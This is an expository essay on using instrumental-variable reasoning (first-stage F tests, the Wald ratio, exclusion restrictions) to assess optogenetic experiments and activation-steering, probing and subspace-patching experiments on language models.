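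In the public reviews of *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*, one reviewer objected that the method did not appear to converge to the true answer even with a large amount of data. The authors agreed that the method was impractical for large systems but replied that, with a better measure of error, it could help after a few thousand trials. The published paper recommends the method for small or sparsely connected networks, or for experiments that stimulate only a few neurons.

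Brighter light strengthens the first stage, but it can also worsen the confounding. In the published simulations with five stimulated neurons, stronger stimulation reduced the error. But in an earlier preprint with the same title, Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2018) stimulated 800 of 1,250 neurons and found that the error grew with the share of flashes that produced a spike. The two versions used different models and estimators, so this comparison is only suggestive. In the published simulations, however, the error was also larger when the light reached a larger share of the network.

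The preprint also contains the only trial of this instrument on real neurons, using recordings from the hippocampus of two mice. The neurons responded to few flashes, so the researchers counted a neuron as refractory for 7.5 milliseconds after a spike, although its absolute refractory period was only about 4 milliseconds. Some neurons counted as refractory could therefore have fired. The estimates often differed from those of cross-correlation, but the trial could not show which method was right because nobody knew the true connections. The published paper omits this trial and tests the method only in simulation.

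Lepperød and colleagues write that the randomness of refractory times "makes or breaks" their approach. They suggest increasing it, for example with a burst of stimulation strong enough to make every neuron fire several times and so scramble their timing. They also note that neuroscientists have not yet tried to build good instruments. Cells engineered to fall silent at random times, for example, would provide a much better instrument than natural refractory periods do.

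### Lasers and the fly brain

Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, use the light itself as the instrument. The connectome is a map of which neurons in the fly's brain form synapses with which others. It does not show how strongly they affect one another in a living fly, and Pospisil and colleagues call this missing set of effects the effectome. They propose estimating it with lasers that flicker at random and independently of one another. Their model of the brain is linear:

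rₜ = W rₜ₋₁ + A Lₜ + εₜ

Here r is the activity of every neuron, L is the power of the lasers, A is the lasers' effect on the neurons, and W is the effectome. Everything else that affects activity is in ε. These other inputs may be correlated across neurons and over time, as long as they are independent of the lasers. For a single laser that stimulates a single neuron D, the effect on another neuron Y one time step later is

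β = Cov(Yₜ₊₁, Lₜ) / Cov(Dₜ, Lₜ)

This is the Wald ratio again, with a continuous instrument. If the lasers stimulate several neurons, the division becomes a matrix inversion, which requires at least as many independent lasers as stimulated neurons. For example, a researcher who drove ten neurons together with one flickering light could not separate their effects.

In a small simulation, two unconnected neurons received the same slowly drifting input. The least-squares estimate showed a connection no matter how much data was used, while the instrumental-variable estimate converged to zero. Pospisil and colleagues then simulated 121,327 neurons with connection strengths based on the connectome, stimulated one neuron and estimated its effect on all the others. The estimates were right on average, but even with the largest sample they were too noisy to account for any of the variation in the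 true effects. Most of the error came from estimating connections that didn't exist.

The connectome helps because only about 0.01 percent of pairs of neurons in the fly form a synapse. Pospisil and colleagues used it as a Bayesian prior, a starting guess that data can override. The guess is close to zero for pairs with no synapse, and for other pairs it depends on the number of synapses and whether they excite or inhibit. This reduced the error at least tenfold, and the resulting estimates explained most of the variation. The simulated brains differed somewhat from the prior, so the prior did not already contain the right answer.

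For one stimulated neuron, their formula reduces to a weighted average:

estimate = (S b + k μ) / (S + k)

where b is the two-stage least squares estimate and μ is the guess from the connectome. S measures how much the laser's predicted effect on the neuron varies over the whole experiment, and k is the noise variance divided by the variance of the prior. When the laser barely moves the neuron, S is small and the estimate stays close to μ. With enough data, S grows and even a wrong guess loses its influence. But a researcher with a weak instrument could get a stable and plausible number that was mostly anatomy.

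These results also depend on favourable settings. Pospisil and colleagues set the laser's power at ten times the noise and chose such values by hand to get reasonable convergence rates. They warn that convergence is slow when noise is high and the laser has little effect, which is the weak-instrument problem. Neither they nor Lepperød and colleagues seem to use econometric tests for it. The experiment would require recording neurons' voltages, stimulating them independently and matching each to the connectome. The techniques exist, but nobody has yet combined them in the fly.

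Real neurons respond nonlinearly. In a more realistic simulation, the method estimated the effect of a small change around the brain's current state, but stronger laser stimulation averages the effect over more states. Pospisil and colleagues therefore recommend as little stimulation as possible, even though weaker stimulation requires more data. Steering involves a similar tradeoff, since the vectors that worked in the translation and past-tense experiments were far larger than natural.

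### Setting a neuron and moving a concept

Two-photon holography shapes laser light to reach chosen neurons. According to *Optimal photostimulation selection for iterative activity maps* (2026), researchers can use it to stimulate those neurons while recording large populations, but testing every possible connection remains impractical. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) adds that precision varies between tools and that the stimulating light can interfere with the recording. The animal's head must also be held still. Even if the light reaches only the chosen neuron, a flash may not always cause a spike, and researchers then still need the Wald ratio to estimate the spike's effect.

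A researcher making a claim about a single activation in a language model can overwrite that activation directly, so she doesn't need a refractory period as an instrument. The main advantage of a connectome is that it lets researchers assume most effects are zero. She can't assume this for a transformer, even though she knows every connection exactly, because nearly all its components communicate through the residual stream.

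If she adds a steering vector and makes a claim about a concept, she is much more like the biologist with an optical fibre, because the vector may move other variables too. She could try to imitate refractoriness by steering every sentence but leaving the direction that encodes "plural" unchanged in a random half of them. The difference between the halves would then come from that direction alone. The experiment on evaluation awareness similarly preserved a refusal direction.

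This design is adapted from the neuroscience, but it has a weakness the original lacks. Lepperød and colleagues know which neuron is refractory because they record its spikes. A language-model researcher has to know which direction encodes "plural" before she can protect it. If she protects the wrong direction, her instrument is for some other variable.

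## How strongly the intervention moves the concept: first-stage tests

The Wald ratio divides by the first stage. The researcher with the "plural" vector therefore needs to know whether her estimate of π mostly reflects the vector or mostly reflects the luck of the sample. Econometricians measure this with the concentration parameter. For an experiment that steers some runs and leaves the others alone, it is

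C = n · p(1 − p) · π²/σ²

Here n is the number of runs, p is the share of them with steering on, and σ is the standard deviation of the probe's reading D among runs with the same steering setting. Keane and Neal give a general version that replaces p(1 − p), the variance of an on–off switch, with the variance of the instrument. p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when half the runs are steered. If she steered only 2 percent of runs, roughly the share of flashes that occurred while a simulated neuron was refractory, it would be about 0.02, and she would need nearly 13 times as many runs to reach the same C.

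She can't observe C because she doesn't know π or σ. If she replaces them with estimates, she gets the first-stage F statistic. With one instrument, F is the square of the first stage's t statistic. Lecture notes from MIT give the average of F as 1 + C/k, where k is the number of instruments. With a single vector, F averages 1 + C, so it averages about 1 even if the vector does nothing.

F is a noisy guide to C, and a larger sample doesn't make it less noisy. At any reasonable sample size, the t statistic behaves roughly like √C plus a standard normal error. To be 95 percent confident that C is at least some value c, she needs approximately

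F ≥ (√c + 1.645)²

For example, confidence that C is at least 5.78 requires an F of about 16.4.

### What each threshold protects

Until the mid-1990s, economists usually accepted an instrument if it passed a significance test at the 5 percent level, which requires an F of about 3.84. Staiger and Stock (1997), in *Instrumental Variables Regression with Weak Instruments*, explained why this is too lenient. Standard theory holds π fixed as the sample grows, so every instrument eventually becomes strong. Staiger and Stock instead let π shrink at the rate that keeps C constant, so a weak instrument stays weak however large the sample.

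A common rule of thumb is that the first-stage F should be above 10. Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?*, describe two goals behind this number. In the worst case, the bias of two-stage least squares should be at most a tenth of the bias of ordinary least squares, and a test at the 5 percent level should reject a true hypothesis at most 15 percent of the time. Only the second goal applies to a single steering vector, because with one instrument the two-stage estimate has no mean, so its bias is undefined.

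The bias matters when there are many instruments, as in the quarter-of-birth study. In an earlier version of their paper, Staiger and Stock (1994) found that estimates of the return to schooling with many instruments approached the least-squares estimate of 6 percent. More reliable estimates fell between 8 and 10 percent.

*Testing for Weak Instruments in Linear IV Regression* (Stock and Yogo, 2002) turned the rule of thumb into a procedure. The researcher decides how much bias or what false rejection rate she will tolerate, finds the smallest C that keeps the worst case within that limit, and then finds the F that makes her confident that C is at least that large. If she will accept a false rejection rate of 10 percent from a nominal 5 percent test, she needs a C of 5.78 and therefore an F of 16.38. The worst case here occurs when U and V, the other causes of the outcome and the treatment,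 are almost perfectly correlated.

*Valid t-ratio Inference for IV* (Lee et al., 2020) shows that the ordinary t test, with its cut-off of 1.96, is correct even in the worst case only if the F threshold is raised to 104.7. Keeping the threshold at 10 would require raising the cut-off for t to 3.43. To use 1.96 without an F statistic, a researcher would have to assume either that F averages more than 142.6 or that the correlation between U and V is below 0.565 in absolute value. About a quarter of the specifications in the paper's sample of published economics papers did not give enough information to compute F.

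The course notes *Lecture 9* list these values together, using Keane and Neal's calculations:

| Observed F | C it supports with 95% confidence | Worst-case false rejections by a 5% t test |
|---|---|---|
| 8.96 | 1.82 | 15% |
| 10.00 | 2.30 | 13.5% |
| 16.38 | 5.78 | 10% |
| 23.10 | 10.00 | 8.6% |
| 50.00 | 29.44 | 6.4% |
| 104.70 | 73.75 | 5% |

Economists disagree about how much this matters with only one instrument. Lal and colleagues cite Angrist and Kolesár's argument that conventional methods are reliable in that case if the errors are independent. The worst cases in the table require extreme confounding, and with milder confounding the t test often rejects too rarely.

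Keane and Neal object that a test can have few false rejections because it almost never rejects at all. They simulated a true effect of 0.3, which they consider large. With a C of 2.30, the value the rule of 10 is based on, the t test detected the effect 2.4 percent of the time when U and V were uncorrelated and 13 percent of the time when their correlation was 0.5. With the same C and a correlation of 0.5, it detected an effect of −0.3 only 0.2 percent of the time. With a C of 73.75, detection rates ranged from 65 to 89 percent.

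Keane and Neal therefore recommend an F of at least 50. Below that, they suspect that ordinary least squares with a serious attempt to control for confounders is better. With strong confounding, 93 percent of the t test's false rejections were in the direction of the least-squares bias even at an F of 105, and one-sided tests became accurate only when F was near 10,000. They prefer a test that stays valid however weak the instrument is. *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* also prefers such a test, and calls screening on F before testing suboptimal.

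For activation interventions, Keane and Neal's argument about power seems more important than the worst-case rejection rates. If the researcher gets an F of 10 and finds no significant effect of "plural" on the verb, she has learned very little about whether the model uses the subject's number. Since runs usually take little compute, an F of 50 seems a more sensible minimum than 10.

### More prompts or a stronger vector

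However, a large F does not imply a large intervention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the researcher records the probe's raw score instead of its probability and rescales it so that σ is 1. Steering is on in half the runs and raises the average score by 0.05, a twentieth of the ordinary spread between sentences.

With 400 prompts, C is 400 × 0.25 × 0.05² = 0.25, and F averages about 1.25. The estimated first stage would have the wrong sign in about 31 percent of experiments. With 40,000 prompts, C is 25 and F averages about 26. F would exceed 10 in roughly 97 percent of experiments, and the estimate would almost never have the wrong sign.

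The extra prompts have removed the statistical weakness, but the vector still moves the concept by only a twentieth of a standard deviation. A vector ten times as effective, with π = 0.5, would also have a C of 25 with only 400 prompts. F would be about the same in both experiments, so researchers should report it together with π in natural units.

A suitable unit is the difference the concept makes in ordinary text. If the average score is 2 points higher for sentences with plural subjects than for those with singular subjects, the weaker vector produces 2.5 percent of that difference and the stronger one produces 25 percent. To estimate the effect of a full change from singular to plural, the researcher must multiply the weaker vector's effect by 40 and the stronger one's by 4. Any curvature in the model's response therefore matters much more for the weaker vector's estimate. Dividing by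 a small π also magnifies any off-target effect, and adding prompts does not reduce this magnification.

The number of prompts can also be misleading. Andrews, Stock and Sun (2018), in *Weak Instruments in IV Regression*, note that many results on weak instruments assume independent observations and errors of equal variance, and that real data often violate these assumptions. Montiel Olea and Pflueger developed a test that does not need them, based on the effective F statistic. With one instrument, the effective F is the squared t statistic, computed with standard errors that allow for unequal variances or clusters of related observations. Lal and colleagues applied this test to 70 published political science designs and found that at least 11 percent had weak instruments. Researchers had often overestimated their instruments' strength by ignoring unequal variances or clustering.

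Researchers often generate prompts from templates, so prompt sets are often clustered. Suppose the 40,000 prompts are 100 variants of each of 400 templates, and the researcher assigns whole templates to steering on or off. If all the variants of a template gave the same reading, the 40,000 prompts would provide only as much information as 400, and the true C would fall back to 0.25. An F computed as if the runs were independent would still average about 26 or more.

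So far, each prompt has been in only one arm. If she runs every sentence both ways, she can use the change in each sentence's reading, which removes the ordinary differences between sentences. For n sentences, the concentration parameter becomes

C = n · π²/τ²

where τ is the standard deviation of the change. This makes a first-stage test easier to pass, sometimes absurdly so. Suppose the probe computes its score as a weighted sum w·h of the numbers in the activation, and she reads it immediately after adding αv. The change is

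w·(h + αv) − w·h = α(w·v)

When the probe reads the same layer where the vector is added, its reading shifts by the same amount for every sentence, so τ is zero. F is then infinite however small α is, unless the vector is exactly perpendicular to the probe's direction. This result depends only on the added vector and the probe's direction, not on the rest of the network. A reading from a later layer is more informative, though the residual stream carries the added vector forward and the probe may partly detect the vector itself.

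### Completeness and selectivity

Interpretability researchers already have a measure of how far an edit moves a concept, the completeness score of Canby and colleagues. They compare the validation probe's prediction after the edit, P̂, with the prediction that a perfect edit would produce, P*:

completeness = 1 − δ(P̂, P*)

The distance δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the edit should change a singular subject to plural, P* gives "plural" a probability of 1, and completeness is simply the probability that the probe gives to "plural". Some methods instead try to remove the concept. P* is then an even split between the k possible values, and the formula is

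completeness = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] · δ(P̂, P*)

Selectivity compares the predictions for some other property before and after the edit:

selectivity = 1 − δ(P̂ₑ, Pₑ)/m

where Pₑ is the prediction before, P̂ₑ the prediction after, and m the largest shift possible from that starting point. For instance (with invented numbers), if the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the shift is 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, and selectivity is about 0.67. An overall score called reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity. A method that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its reliability is close to zero.

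Canby and colleagues started with more than a million Wikipedia sentences and kept those for which BERT's vocabulary included both forms of the verb. They used 40 percent to train the validation probes, 40 percent to train the probes used for the edits, and the rest for testing. In ordinary text, the subject's number correlates with the nearby noun's, so a validation probe for the subject might have relied partly on the nearby noun. To prevent this, they selected the validation probes' training sentences to remove the correlation. In the final layer, the validation probes identified the subject's number 99.4 percent of the time and the nearby noun's number 88.4 percent of the time.

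The six methods they compared fall into three families:

- INLP and RLACE remove the directions from which a linear classifier can predict the subject's number.
- AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the activation across to the opposite number.
- FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack search for a limited change to the activation that makes a nonlinear probe predict the opposite number. They are adversarial attacks, methods of fooling a classifier.

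Each method has a setting for its strength. Raising it generally increased completeness and reduced selectivity. At the setting with the highest reliability, the final-layer scores were:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| FGSM | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| AutoAttack | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 |
| PGD | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 |
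| INLP | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| RLACE | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |

The three attacks were the most reliable methods in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. PGD and FGSM achieved the best compromise overall, in layer 4. INLP and RLACE came last in nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number more linearly in its later layers, though they don't regard the results as a direct test of this.

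Edits with higher reliability also tended to have larger effects on BERT's choice of verb, mostly because they were more complete. Before editing, BERT preferred the correct verb 98.62 percent of the time. At most settings, AlterRep almost always made it choose the wrong verb. The attacks could have as large an effect, but only at settings beyond their most reliable ones, where selectivity was much lower. If BERT uses the subject's number, the reduced form βπ should grow with the first stage, as it did here. But the attacks' largest effects came with the most collateral change, so completeness alone may not explain them.

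Completeness resembles a first stage because both describe an edit's effect on a probe's reading, but only the first stage subtracts the reading without the edit. Canby and colleagues don't discuss instruments, but this difference follows from the definitions. In the running example, D is the probability of "plural". Completeness is the average of D with steering on, 0.6, while the first stage, π, is 0.6 minus the unsteered average of 0.1. If the unsteered average had also been 0.6, completeness would still be 0.6 but π would be zero. This probably matters little for their edits, since such accurate probes would seldom give the wrong grammatical number much probability beforehand. It could matter a lot for a vaguer concept such as evaluation awareness.

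Completeness also doesn't measure sampling error. Canby and colleagues had about 305,000 test sentences, and even RLACE's completeness of 0.296 had a standard error of only 0.0013. Low completeness in their table therefore indicates a change that clearly occurred but was small or unsuitable. A researcher with 20 prompts could report a completeness of 0.9 and still have a very imprecise first stage.

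The removal methods may score low partly because of the probes. A sentence can have "boys" in place of "boy", but no English sentence has a subject without number, so the validation probes were never trained on activations like those INLP and RLACE produce. Canby and colleagues think this lack of a natural counterpart is probably why INLP did so much worse than AlterRep with the same classifiers.

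A 2026 follow-up, *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M on the same kind of sentences. Its new method, HDMI, moves the activation in the direction that most increases the logit of the desired verb minus the logit of the original one, so it needs no probe to construct the edit. On Llama, HDMI had a completeness of 0.941 and a selectivity of 0.812, compared with 0.949 and 0.654 for AlterRep. On Pythia, HDMI scored 0.934 and 0.854, while AlterRep scored 0.995 and 0.323. HDMI also did well on most of the other grammatical tasks tested. One exception, on Llama, was a task using sentences in which a word such as "who" stands in for a missing subject. HDMI had perfect completeness on that task but a selectivity of only 0.465.

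AlterRep's selectivity in the final layer was 0.716 in BERT, 0.654 in Llama and 0.323 in Pythia. A score from one model may not hold in another, so a researcher needs to measure the first stage in the model and layer she is studying.

HDMI's high scores also don't make it a good instrument. The logit difference it increases is the outcome Y, and an edit that targets the outcome cannot show that the concept affects the outcome, however strong its first stage. In the final layer, where the paper ran its main tests, the edit raises Y by direct arithmetic whether or not the model represents number. The probe may then classify the activation as plural because a preference for "lock" usually accompanies a plural subject. The method was designed to change what an activation encodes, though, and the paper evaluated it only with validation probes.

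### Steering at its natural size

Completeness also cannot exceed 1, so once the probe is certain of "plural", pushing ten times harder leaves the score unchanged. A researcher who wants a larger F may still be tempted to push harder. If the probe's raw score rises in proportion to α, then C rises with α², and doubling the vector's size raises C as much as using four times as many prompts. Economists can seldom strengthen an instrument this way, because instruments such as birth month cannot be scaled up.

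In their translation and past-tense experiments, Shih and colleagues compared steering at its usual strength with steering at the natural size. As a reference, they took 64 new prompts per model and replaced the last token's activation in the version with shuffled examples with the one from the correct version, at the chosen layer and at every later layer. This gave the right answer on all 64 prompts. They expressed other effects as fractions of this one:

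| | Qwen, past tense | Llama, translation |
|---|---|---|
| Length of natural change (median) | 2.74 | 0.78 |
| Length of steering vector | 210.80 | 20.22 |
| Effect of full vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Effect of vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Effect of correct activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |

Small vectors may work in much the same way as large ones, at least in Qwen, but far too weakly to explain the behaviour. These results do not establish a threshold below which steering stops working. In Qwen, the full vector was 77 times the natural size. If the effect were strictly proportional to vector size, the natural-size vector would have an effect of 0.544/77, or about 0.007, which is what Shih and colleagues observed. For Llama, the same calculation predicts 0.032, about twice the observed effect.

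A researcher could detect an effect this small by running enough prompts. If the first stage were also proportional, shrinking the Qwen vector to its natural size would divide C by 77². She would then need about 5,900 times as many prompts to restore C, and would end up with a precise estimate of a very small contribution.

Shih and colleagues also tested other directions at the same length as the full vector. In Llama, only the vector for the task had a large effect, and the comparison directions had effects from −0.316 to 0.085. In Qwen, three other structured directions had effects of 0.612 to 0.665, larger than the effect of the task vector, while a random direction had an effect of 0.175. A large enough intervention in Qwen evidently changes the answer for reasons that have little to do with the vector's intended meaning.

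Each task, layer and strength was chosen because steering worked well there, and the edits were made only at the last token of the prompt. The results therefore don't show how often steering is unnaturally large. The relevant natural state may also be spread over several layers, which would explain why copying the correct activation at one layer had so little effect.

Neither of these models had a known internal variable that could serve as D, but the models that Shih and colleagues trained to track a hidden state did. In one version of that task, a steering vector produced the intended next state in 64.3 percent of new examples, compared with 80 percent for a direct edit of the stored state. Only 5.7 to 13.4 percent of the steering edit's squared length lay in the directions that stored the state. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that later layers might have converted the rest into a change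 of state. Still, someone who measured only the output would have had no reason to suspect that the two edits were so different.

A report of a steering experiment should therefore give F, π, and the length of the edit relative to the natural change. Ideally it would give π at several strengths, including the natural one. If π per unit of α changes as the vector grows, the strong intervention is not just a scaled-up version of the weak one.

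### Flexible probes and alignment maps

In all these calculations, the first stage measured for an edit depends on the probe. When Canby and colleagues replaced their nonlinear validation probes with linear ones, INLP and RLACE had higher completeness and lower selectivity. Both methods remove what a linear classifier can use, so a linear probe is less able to detect what is left. The ranking of the methods within each layer stayed the same, which supports the comparison between methods but doesn't establish which set of numbers is right.

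Adversarial attacks such as FGSM carry a related risk, because they find changes that make one probe predict "plural", and a second probe may share that probe's mistakes. Canby and colleagues trained the two sets of probes on separate sentences, which keeps the validation probe from learning errors specific to the first probe's training sentences, but both could still learn mistakes that any classifier would learn from such data. In either case, π would look large without a matching change in the information BERT uses.

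The problem becomes much worse when a researcher uses the same flexible tool to search for the concept and to test the intervention. This can happen with the alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues studied, because researchers train such a map until its swaps change the output as the algorithm predicts. They could easily take a high success rate as evidence that the swaps set the variable perfectly, with a first stage of 1, even if the network has no such variable.

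In one task, the correct answer was "yes" if the inputs matched within both pairs or within neither. With linear maps, swapping the intermediate answers worked much less well in the third layer of a small trained network than in earlier layers, which would normally suggest that the information had become harder to reach. With nonlinear maps, the success rate was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also succeeded on more than 80 percent of held-out examples in networks with random weights.

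They found the same pattern in Pythia models on the task of identifying which of two people receives something. The models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learned the task, but nonlinear maps could still align them with an algorithm that solves it. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn it only after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results at every stage, including before training began. Simpler maps succeeded only later in training, and linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. A linear map's success therefore tracked the model's ability much more closely than the eight-layer map's did.

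Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had a similar argument about probes years earlier. Some proposed testing whether a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, and others proposed reporting its accuracy together with its complexity. Neither proposal settled how complex a probe should be. Requiring linear probes is at best a partial answer, because π comes out too small if the network encodes the concept nonlinearly.

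A placebo first stage, which I'd derive from these controls, is a more practical safeguard. The researcher repeats the whole procedure, including training the probe or map, in a copy of the network with random weights. She also tests the trained network with random vectors of the same length in place of her own. If either version gives a π close to the original, the apparent strength comes from the measurement or from the size of the push. In the experiment on evaluation awareness, random neurons produced more than half of the selected neurons' effect on the probe, so an F statistic for the full effect would have greatly overstated the part specific to the selected neurons.

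## Effects that bypass the targeted concept: the exclusion restriction

A first-stage test covers only the vector's effect on the concept. It gives no information about the off-target effect δ, which is the change in the verb scores that the "plural" vector causes by other routes. To see how much harm this does, add it to the outcome equation:

Y = βD + δZ + U

D = πZ + V

Substituting the second equation into the first gives Y = (βπ + δ)Z + (βV + U). The reduced form is now βπ + δ, so in a large sample the Wald ratio converges to

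ρ/π = β + δ/π

Suppose the vector raises the probe's reading by 0.05 and also raises the logit difference by 0.02 without going through the concept. The ratio is then too large by 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. This error does not depend on the number of prompts, so running more of them only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. If the ratio has a standard error of 0.4 with 1,000 prompts, a 95 percent confidence interval still contains the true β about 83 percent of the time. With 100,000 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.04 and the interval almost never contains β.

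Bound, Jaeger and Baker (1995), in *Problems With Instrumental Variables Estimation*, made economists take this seriously. They complained that empirical researchers had largely ignored the formula, which they did not present as new. Their example was quarter of birth. In the 1980 census, young children born in the first quarter lived in families whose log income per person was 0.0238 lower than other families'. Earlier studies had found a correlation of at least 0.4 between parents' and children's incomes. On those figures, men born in the first quarter should earn about 0.95 percent less because of their family background, and the actual gap for men born in the 1930s was 1.1 percent.

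Here δ is about −0.0095 and π is about −0.1, so δ/π is about 0.095. The Wald ratio for these men was 0.1020, so family background could account for nearly all of it. The calculation is rough because it uses children from 1980 to stand in for men born half a century earlier, and because some of the effect of family income passes through schooling. Strictly, a link between family income and birth dates violates independence rather than exclusion, but it affects the ratio in the same way.

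Bound and colleagues also compared this error with the error the instrument was meant to remove. The correlation between quarter of birth and schooling was about 0.01. By their formula, the instrument therefore produces as large an error as ordinary least squares if its correlation with the other causes of wages is one hundredth of schooling's correlation with them. Lal and colleagues warn that weak instruments and exclusion failures make each other worse, and think researchers should deal with exclusion when they design a study. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) derives a more general formula, in which the instrument's strength scales the bias from both kinds of violation.

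A high F statistic does not prevent off-target effects from biasing the estimate. With a large enough sample, F can be high even when the first-stage coefficient π is only 0.05, and dividing by 0.05 still multiplies any off-target effect by 20.

### A stronger push or a different direction

Since a small π causes the magnification, the obvious remedy is to push harder. Whether this works depends on how π and δ grow with the steering strength α. The table continues the invented example, with π growing in proportion to α:

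| Strength | π | δ, if proportional to α | Error δ/π | δ, if proportional to α² | Error δ/π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 1.6 |

If both effects grow in proportion to the dose, quadrupling the dose raises the concentration parameter sixteenfold but does not change the error. If the off-target effect grows faster, a higher dose increases both F and the error. This seems likely at high doses when D is a probability, because the probe's reading cannot exceed 1 but the logit difference can keep rising. If the concept responds only to large doses, a higher dose would instead reduce the error.

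A researcher might therefore test several doses and check whether the Wald ratio stays the same. If it changes, either exclusion or linearity has failed. A constant ratio doesn't show that exclusion holds, because a proportional off-target effect would also produce one.

Changing the direction of the vector can help where changing its length cannot. For small pushes,

π = α(a·v) and δ = α(b·v)

where a describes how fast the concept responds to movement in each direction, and b describes how fast the outcome responds by other routes. The error is (b·v)/(a·v), so α cancels but v does not. In two dimensions, let the first coordinate affect only the concept and the second affect only the verb scores directly, with a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). The vector (1, 0.4) has an error of 0.4 at any length, while (1, 0) has none.

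Nobody knows b in a real model, but researchers can try to build cleaner vectors. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) varied only the source of the activations used to build the vector and kept the method of adding it fixed. This substantially changed steering success across three models and four task families. Subtracting content shared between prompts gave cleaner and more stable vectors. The strongest vectors came from the point at which the model was about to produce the behaviour. That is good for control but worrying for an instrument, because activations from just before the output may carry a direct push towards that output as well as the concept. Steering success is a reduced form, so it cannot separate the direct effect from the effect through the concept. Selectivity scores help a little more, but they measure changes in other concepts, not the effect of those changes on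 the outcome.

### Dormant and disconnected directions

Interpretability researchers have argued about a very similar problem in subspace patching, which replaces only part of an activation. To patch along a direction v of length 1, the experimenter takes the activation h_B from the current run and gives it the value that another run's activation h_A has along v:

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

Everything perpendicular to v stays the same. If the output changes as it would if some concept had changed, that does not by itself show that v encodes the concept.

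Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this inference can go wrong. For example, an activation could have two coordinates. The first differs between inputs A and B but is causally disconnected, meaning that it has no effect on later layers. The second is dormant, meaning that it has the same value for both inputs but would change the output if it moved. If h_A = (−1, 0) and h_B = (1, 0), patching either coordinate alone from A into B leaves the output unchanged. Patching along the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2, gives (0, −1), which changes the output because the difference in the disconnected coordinate has moved the dormant one.

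They also built a small network in which the effect is exact. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values and combines them:

hidden values = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The third value carries x to the output. Suppose the current input is 1 and the other input is 5. Patching the third value changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching along the sum of the first two directions gives hidden values of (3, 2, 1), which also produce an output of 5 (2 × 2 + 1). Someone who saw only the outputs could not tell the two patches apart.

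Let the treatment D be the third hidden value. The diagonal patch leaves it at 1, so π is zero and the whole change in the output is off-target. A probe could easily obscure this, because the first hidden value also equals x on every ordinary input and the probe might read x from there. Its reading would then rise from 1 to 3, giving a Wald ratio of (5 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 2, even though the first hidden value has no effect on the output.

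To look for this in a real model, Makelov and colleagues used GPT-2 small and the task of working out which of two people receives something. Each prompt introduces both people by name, repeats the giver's name and stops just before the recipient's. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal about which name came first, and that later heads use it to pick the right name. An MLP in layer 8 lies between them but had seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. They trained one direction inside this MLP and another in the residual stream, then tested both on new names and sentence templates:

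| Patch | Average fall in logit difference | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A fall of more than 100 percent means that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name. Removing the component of the MLP direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero eliminated most of the direction's effect, and replacing the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model give the right answer. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. For that direction, though, "disconnected" is only approximate, and refers to the part that three of the later heads do not read.

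They found a stronger version of the same pattern for facts. In GPT-2 XL, they trained a direction in an MLP that made the model give the wrong city for a landmark. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP did almost nothing. They think this explains why researchers can edit a fact by changing a layer that does not seem to store it.

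Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. An MLP's hidden layer has more dimensions than its output, so many hidden directions cannot affect the output, and some of these will usually correlate with the concept. The researchers also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which is hard to explain if the direction encodes something the MLP learned.

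Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the search method being criticized, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their main objection is that a faithful direction can also have a large disconnected part, because the directions in which inputs move activations need not line up with the directions that later weights respond to. They call this a fact about the geometry of representations.

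Wu and colleagues support the objection with the small network. Makelov and colleagues themselves consider the third hidden value the faithful one, but the test rejects it. When Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of that direction, only 20 percent of the patch's effect remained, and the output rose from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

This figure depends on the direction's length. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues did not rescale it to length 1. They note that the original code does, and write that this would make the apparent illusion larger, but direct calculation gives the opposite result. The shortened direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), which becomes (0, 2, 1)/√5 after rescaling. Patching along it gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the faithful direction passes. The misleading diagonal direction becomes the same vector after rescaling,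 so it passes too. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40 percent of its effect, more than the faithful direction keeps. Either way, the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, so Wu and colleagues' broader point still holds.

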